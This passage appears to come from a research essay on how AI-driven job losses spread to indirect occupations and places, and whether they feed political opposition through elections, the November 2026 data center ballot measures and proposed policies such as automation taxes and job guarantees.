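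Sales growth at the firms that use AI affects the result most. If only sales growth changes from the neutral case, the total ranges from 1,190 (at 18% growth) to 5,260 (at 0%), because sales growth affects both the firms' own hiring and their orders from suppliers. If only the outcome for displaced workers changes, the total ranges from 3,790 to 4,860. The 18% comes from the earlier example with a price elasticity of 2, and growth would be zero if firms kept all their savings. A good estimate of how customers respond to lower prices would therefore help a forecaster more than a slightly better exposure score.

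The 4,000 direct losses are also uncertain. If firms replaced only 1,000 workers and everything else shrank in proportion, every job figure in the table would be a quarter as large.

### Exposure maps and where indirect losses would fall

Researchers map AI exposure by combining national scores with each area's mix of jobs. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts will likely differ* estimates that AI could change at least half the tasks of 43% of workers in San Jose, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. Indeed Hiring Lab scored 386 metro areas using job postings up to May 2026. San Jose scored highest at 59, followed by Seattle, Washington, San Francisco and Austin. Homosassa Springs, Florida, and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, scored lowest at about 40.

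These maps look very different from maps of earlier automation, which showed factory towns as the most exposed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues similarly found that newer AI measures give higher scores to better-paid occupations, while an older automation measure gave higher scores to worse-paid ones.

Some indirect losses would occur in the same places as the direct ones. If software engineers in San Jose lose their jobs, nearby restaurants and nannies lose customers, so a map of exposure scores would show the right metro area but miss the other affected occupations. Within the metro area, the indirect losses may be greatest near the engineers' homes, while a map based on job postings or workplaces shows where they work.

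Other losses would occur in places the maps show as safe. Las Vegas has relatively few exposed office workers, but its hotels and casinos sell to visitors from cities with many. Gettysburg also depends partly on tourists. If families in Washington or Los Angeles cancel vacations after a layoff, hotel housekeepers could lose work in a metro area with one of the lowest scores in the country. Factory towns could also lose orders for cars and furniture.

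Most places differ little in exposure. Brookings puts the average at 35% in highly urban counties and 30% in rural ones, and Indeed's average of 44 is only four points above its minimum. In the metro example, the same number of direct losses led to totals that differed almost sixfold. Two places with nearly identical scores could therefore fare very differently, depending on whether local firms win new business and where those firms' customers live.

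Indeed reports that job postings are somewhat lower overall in highly exposed metro areas. That fits direct displacement, but it could also reflect the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring. A better map would combine exposure scores with data on where local businesses' customers live and what jobs they have.

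## Do indirect job losses create political pressure on AI deployment?

Indirect job losses can create political pressure on AI deployment, but the people who lose their jobs may not blame AI. After earlier waves of job loss, many voters in the affected places moved toward nationalist and conservative politicians. In November 2026, Americans voted against data center development in 40 of 41 local contests, but they mostly voiced concerns about electricity, water and land.

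The first of two opposing predictions is that indirect losses widen the opposition to AI. In the metro area described in the previous section, firms replaced 4,000 workers with AI. Low-score occupations lost another 870 jobs in the neutral case and 2,210 in the amplifying one, so 22% to 55% more people would have a grievance. Many others would keep their jobs but get fewer hours, or smaller raises because former office workers were applying for the same work.

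The second prediction is that most of these people will blame something other than AI. A claims clerk who has watched the software take over knows why the job disappeared, but a waiter knows only that fewer people come in for dinner. The restaurant's owner may not know that the regulars worked for an insurer, let alone that the insurer automated. The waiter may blame the president, foreign trade or immigrants looking for restaurant work.

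### Import competition and American elections

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, studied how places voted after imports from China grew. They measured exposure for a whole commuting zone, based on its mix of industries, so their results include the votes of waiters and shop assistants as well as factory workers. They compared areas at the 75th percentile of exposure with areas at the 25th:

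- The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.9 percentage points more in the exposed areas between 2000 and 2008. By 2016 the difference was about 1 point.
- The chance of electing a conservative Republican to the House of Representatives rose by 13 points more between 2002 and 2016, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats.
- In counties where non-Hispanic white people were a minority, the chance of electing a liberal Democrat rose by about 21 points more.

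The first two results are imprecise, with margins of error that just include zero. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". Anger at incumbents can't fully explain the presidential result, because a Republican was president in 2008 and the exposed counties still moved toward the Republican candidate.

A rough calculation suggests that people other than the displaced factory workers changed their votes. Industries that competed with Chinese imports lost about 560,000 jobs to that competition, equal to roughly 0.4% of the votes cast in 2008. If an exposed area lost three times that share, half of those workers already voted Republican, and all the others switched parties, the Republican share would rise by only about 0.6 points. The calculation undercounts the workers affected, because more people are laid off than the net loss of jobs implies. It also can't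 show whether the other voters had lost work indirectly, had a laid-off relative or were worried about their town.

Small shifts can still affect policy. Autor and colleagues cite research by Feigenbaum and Hall, who found that members of Congress from districts with more import competition gave more support to protectionist trade bills. The effect was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats, and about twice as large in competitive ones. Members of either party whose districts lose jobs to AI might likewise vote to restrict it.

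Indirect job losses would create political pressure on AI deployment only if voters connected them to AI. Chinese imports hurt particular industries in particular towns, which made the cause easy to recognize. AI exposure varies much less from place to place, so residents are less likely to be able to point to one obvious closure in their town.

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, studied industrial robots and voting in 14 Western European countries. One of their two measures of robot exposure is regional and follows the method that Acemoglu and Restrepo used for American commuting zones.

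The individual measure is more unusual. A score based on a person's current occupation would miss many of the people whom robots had hurt. Someone who lost a factory job and now cleans a fast-food restaurant would look safe, and someone who was still unemployed would have no score at all. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, education and region:

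individual exposure = growth in the country's robots × average automation score of the jobs the person would probably have held

Suppose people who match a given description had a 60% chance of working in a factory job with a score of 0.8 and a 40% chance of working in a shop job with a score of 0.5. Their average score is 0.68 (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5). A restaurant cleaner who matches the description also gets 0.68, regardless of the score for cleaning.

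The table compares the two studies. Each row shows the effect of higher exposure on votes for the party or parties named.

| Study | Exposure measured for | Size of the difference in exposure | Effect on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | Whole local economy | 75th percentile compared with 25th | Republican presidential candidate: +0.9 points (2000–2008) |
| Anelli and colleagues, election results | Whole region | One standard deviation | Radical right: +1.8 points |
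| Anelli and colleagues, survey answers | Whole region | One standard deviation | Radical right: +1.4 points |
| Anelli and colleagues, survey answers | Individual | One standard deviation | Radical right: +1.3 to +2.8 points |

The 1.8-point effect is large relative to radical-right parties' average vote share of 5.7%. In the last row, the larger figure is based on Frey and Osborne's automation scores, and the smaller one on scores from a 1997 survey of workers' own views about technology.

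Neither measure clearly predicts votes better. The individual effect barely changes when the researchers compare people within the same region, so it doesn't simply reflect where people live. A later version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), reports that regional comparisons hide patterns of economic distress visible among individuals, because every region has winners as well as losers.

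But where people live also seems to matter. The survey estimate of 1.4 points compares people of similar age, sex and education who live in different regions. Part of that effect could come from service workers who lost customers, and part from the higher chance of having a factory job in regions with more robots. To separate the two, researchers would have to test whether service workers with the same individual exposure vote differently when their region has more robots.

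Anelli and colleagues also measured exposure using people's current occupations, which meant leaving out everyone without a job. They again found that exposure raised support for the radical right. This measure is the closest parallel to today's AI exposure scores, and the result suggests that such scores can predict some political discontent.

They are less useful for predicting what discontented voters will demand. Exposure to robots moved votes toward right-wing parties that favored protectionism and away from mainstream parties on both sides. Left-wing parties gained nothing, even though they were more likely to offer compensation. People more exposed to robots were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

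### Whom do workers blame?

Before chatbots, few Americans thought of automation as a political problem. In a 2016 national election survey, only three of 3,650 answers to an open question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. In the same survey, workers in occupations at higher risk of computerization were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and immigration, even after adjusting for party, education and import competition.

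The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in which participants learned about the jobs machines might take. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), participants kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the bigger threat to jobs. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports that the information also did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for new technology.

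Automation may increase hostility toward immigrants. Anelli and colleagues cite an experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz in which people had to choose whom to lay off. Participants chose more immigrants when the reason for the layoffs was automation than when it was a general restructuring.

These results favor the second prediction, but they may be out of date because AI is now much more prominent and employers name it as a cause of layoffs. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that US companies cited AI for 121,401 announced job cuts between January and October, about 20% of the total.

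Such announcements could lead voters who believe them to oppose AI over job losses it didn't cause. Kate Fortmueller, who researches labor in film and television, told Cameron that AI often seems to be a "convenient boogey-man" for executives who want to cut staff anyway.

Indirect losses are still likely to go unnoticed. Companies cited economic conditions for 130,531 job cuts, slightly more than they attributed to AI. If a restaurant chain laid off waiters because its customers had lost their jobs to AI, it would probably tell the waiters that the weak economy was the reason.

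### Fear of AI outside the most exposed jobs

Workers who don't use AI also worry about losing their jobs to it. American workers surveyed through the first half of 2026 put their chance of losing a job to generative AI within two years at about 20% on average. Those who used it at work averaged about 25%, so if they made up 40% of workers, the others would have averaged about 17%. But fear rises with hours of use and is strongest among people who use AI for the core of their job, such as programming.

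People had these fears even though job postings and layoffs in more exposed occupations showed no clear response to the spread of generative AI. Political pressure could therefore build before many people lose work, directly or indirectly.

People may also oppose AI because of what it could do to others. Heinrich and Witko, in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that self-interest and concern for society probably both shape workers' views on regulation. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* describes a mid-2023 British study consistent with this. Researchers usually expect people whose own jobs are at risk to want more government protection, but the study found that people also weighed other considerations. ChatGPT was still new then, and the study's researchers say self-interest may matter more as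 the winners and losers become clearer.

This complicates the first prediction. A waiter who supports limits on AI may have lost customers, have a daughter who can't find her first office job, or simply think AI is bad for the country, so widespread opposition is not by itself evidence of widespread indirect losses.

For *What is Work For?* (2026), Jacobs, who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to see the system as rigged. The link was strongest among those who valued their work for its purpose, community or status. Causation may run in both directions, since people who already distrust politics may also be more likely to expect AI to harm jobs.

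Expected harm to an industry is a broader measure than an occupation's exposure score. A receptionist and a cook at the same hotel have very different scores, but both may worry about their jobs if business travelers stop coming.

### What voters rejected in November 2026

Voters showed their clearest opposition yet to the AI industry in the 2026 midterm elections. Ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, and 40 went against development, according to a J.P. Morgan count that Cameron cites. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Some Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and others banned all data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

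Several grievances lay behind these votes:

- **Electricity and water:** Trapnell reports that voters worried about demand for both and about pressure on local utilities. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.
- **Land, noise and local control:** Data centers take up large sites, and their cooling systems and generators are loud. Fox Business' *Voters reject data center expansion across US* (2026) also mentions local control and the economic impact of AI.
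- **Subsidies for technology firms:** In Texas, the winning Democratic Senate candidate, James Talarico, called for an end to a sales tax exemption for data centers. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion and quotes an organizer who says rural voters saw schools closing while data centers received billions.
- **Jobs:** Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, connects signs against data centers near Philadelphia with public anger over AI layoffs. Cameron writes that fears about employment partly fuel the opposition to AI, but also that data centers stood in for wider worries about the cost of living.

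The vote counts don't measure how much each grievance mattered. Job fears may have persuaded some people who would otherwise have accepted a data center, but households with rising electricity bills had enough reason to vote against one anyway. The measures also appeared where companies wanted to build, rather than where AI displaces workers. Most were in Ohio and Illinois, while San Jose and Seattle have the highest AI exposure.

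Researchers could separate the motives by comparing precincts, because each motive predicts a different pattern:

| Main motive | Where support for restrictions should be strongest |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices | Where bills have risen most, even far from the site |
| Water, land and noise | Close to the site |
| Distrust of technology firms | Where the company receives large tax breaks or has kept its plans secret |
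| Direct job losses | Where many residents have exposed jobs or have recently lost them |
| Indirect job losses | Where many residents work in shops and restaurants that have lost customers |

The last two would be hard to tell apart, because laid-off office workers and the people who served them often live in the same area. A survey that asked voters about their own jobs would help.

Voters may slow AI down, whatever their motives. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, expects political resistance to raise costs and lengthen delays, although she notes that earlier efforts to slow construction were temporary or struggled to advance. Cameron also cites an analysis by Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek in which regulation and public skepticism limit AI adoption and keep its labor-market effects manageable. In that case, a forecast that ignored politics would overstate both direct and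 indirect job losses.

### Whom would the proposed policies reach?

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, distinguishes policies that compensate people for losses from policies that govern how fast and on what terms employers deploy AI. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) uses four categories: brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. For indirect losses, the most important feature of a policy is whether it requires workers to show that AI caused the loss.

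In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. The reporting would do little for workers who lose their jobs indirectly. A restaurant that laid off waiters because it had too few customers would have nothing to report, since it hadn't used AI to replace anyone. The reports could still help researchers find indirect losses by showing where and when the direct ones happened. They would be less useful if employers mostly responded to AI by hiring fewer people, unless the law also covered positions that companies left unfilled.

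An automation tax could protect the waiter's job by preventing some of the layoffs that deprive the restaurant of customers. If the job disappeared anyway, the revenue would help the waiter only if the government spent it on everyone out of work, because a program for people replaced by AI would leave the waiter out. Support for such a tax may divide along party lines. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) finds that, in surveys from 2022 and 2023, Republican officials were less supportive than Democratic officials of taxing companies' use of robots and of retraining people who lose their jobs to AI.

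Limits on AI deployment could help people who depend on exposed workers' spending, but only if the limits apply where employers use AI. If an Ohio town bans data centers, an insurer there can still replace its clerks with AI that runs in another state, and the town's electricians lose the chance to work on data center construction. A national limit on how employers use AI would protect the jobs of more of a local restaurant's customers, but it would also prevent price cuts and new hiring that might have brought in other customers.

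The problem of proving what caused a job loss arises most directly with payments to displaced workers. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US program for people who lost work because of imports, covered some employees of suppliers but not a waiter whose customers had worked at a closed factory. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) proposes insurance against disruption from AI. To reach a waiter whose customers lost their jobs to AI, this insurance would have to cover job losses whatever their cause.

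A universal payment avoids that problem. Garekar reports that policymakers have discussed government stakes in AI companies, and several politicians want to use AI profits to pay every American a dividend. A waiter would receive the same dividend as a clerk, but the money might replace only a small part of either one's pay.

Gene Sperling (2026), who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, objects in *On AI* that such payments accept high unemployment instead of preventing it. He wants full employment to be the main goal of AI policy. Irwin and Brown report that his plan would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

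Of these proposals, Sperling's fits indirect losses best. A former waiter could apply for one of the new jobs without knowing or proving why the old one ended. People who kept their jobs could benefit too, because employers have to offer better pay and conditions when workers have other options. This would offset the pressure on pay and conditions from displaced office workers looking for jobs.

The plan would have to be large to have that effect. If each job cost $60,000 a year in pay and benefits, a million jobs would cost $60 billion a year. Some of the jobs would require training or a license, and they might not be in the places that had lost work. As with employment subsidies, the extra spending would also do more good in a slump than in an economy near full employment.

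Jacobs's survey partly supports Sperling's emphasis on work. One in five workers said they would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income of up to 120% of their salary. But most people would leave for a guaranteed income equal to their current pay, so a generous payment would satisfy many.

### Do exposure scores predict where opposition arises?

Task-exposure scores predict some of the political pressure. Research on robots found that people in more automatable occupations supported the radical right more, and American workers who use AI most are the most afraid of losing their jobs to it. In a British survey, 24% of workers expected to lose out from AI and 10% expected to gain. Their expectations partly matched their occupations' exposure scores, but also depended on education, age, gender and whether they worked in the public or private sector.

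Exposure scores are less informative about which policies people want. British workers who expected to lose from AI were about as supportive of redistribution as those who expected to gain. The two groups differed on immigration and on investment in education and training, and exposure scores could not explain the pattern. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that most researchers ask about AI's risks and benefits in general rather than about specific rules, so it is hard to tell whether a worried clerk would vote for an automation tax, a ban on data centers or neither.

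There is too little evidence to show whether indirect job losses have increased opposition to AI. A direct test would compare waiters in suburbs where many office workers have lost their jobs to AI with waiters in similar suburbs where few have, accounting for differences in electricity prices and nearby data centers. If indirect losses increase opposition, waiters in the harder-hit suburbs should be more supportive of restricting AI. If they blame something else, they may be angrier at the government or at immigrants but feel the same about AI as waiters elsewhere.
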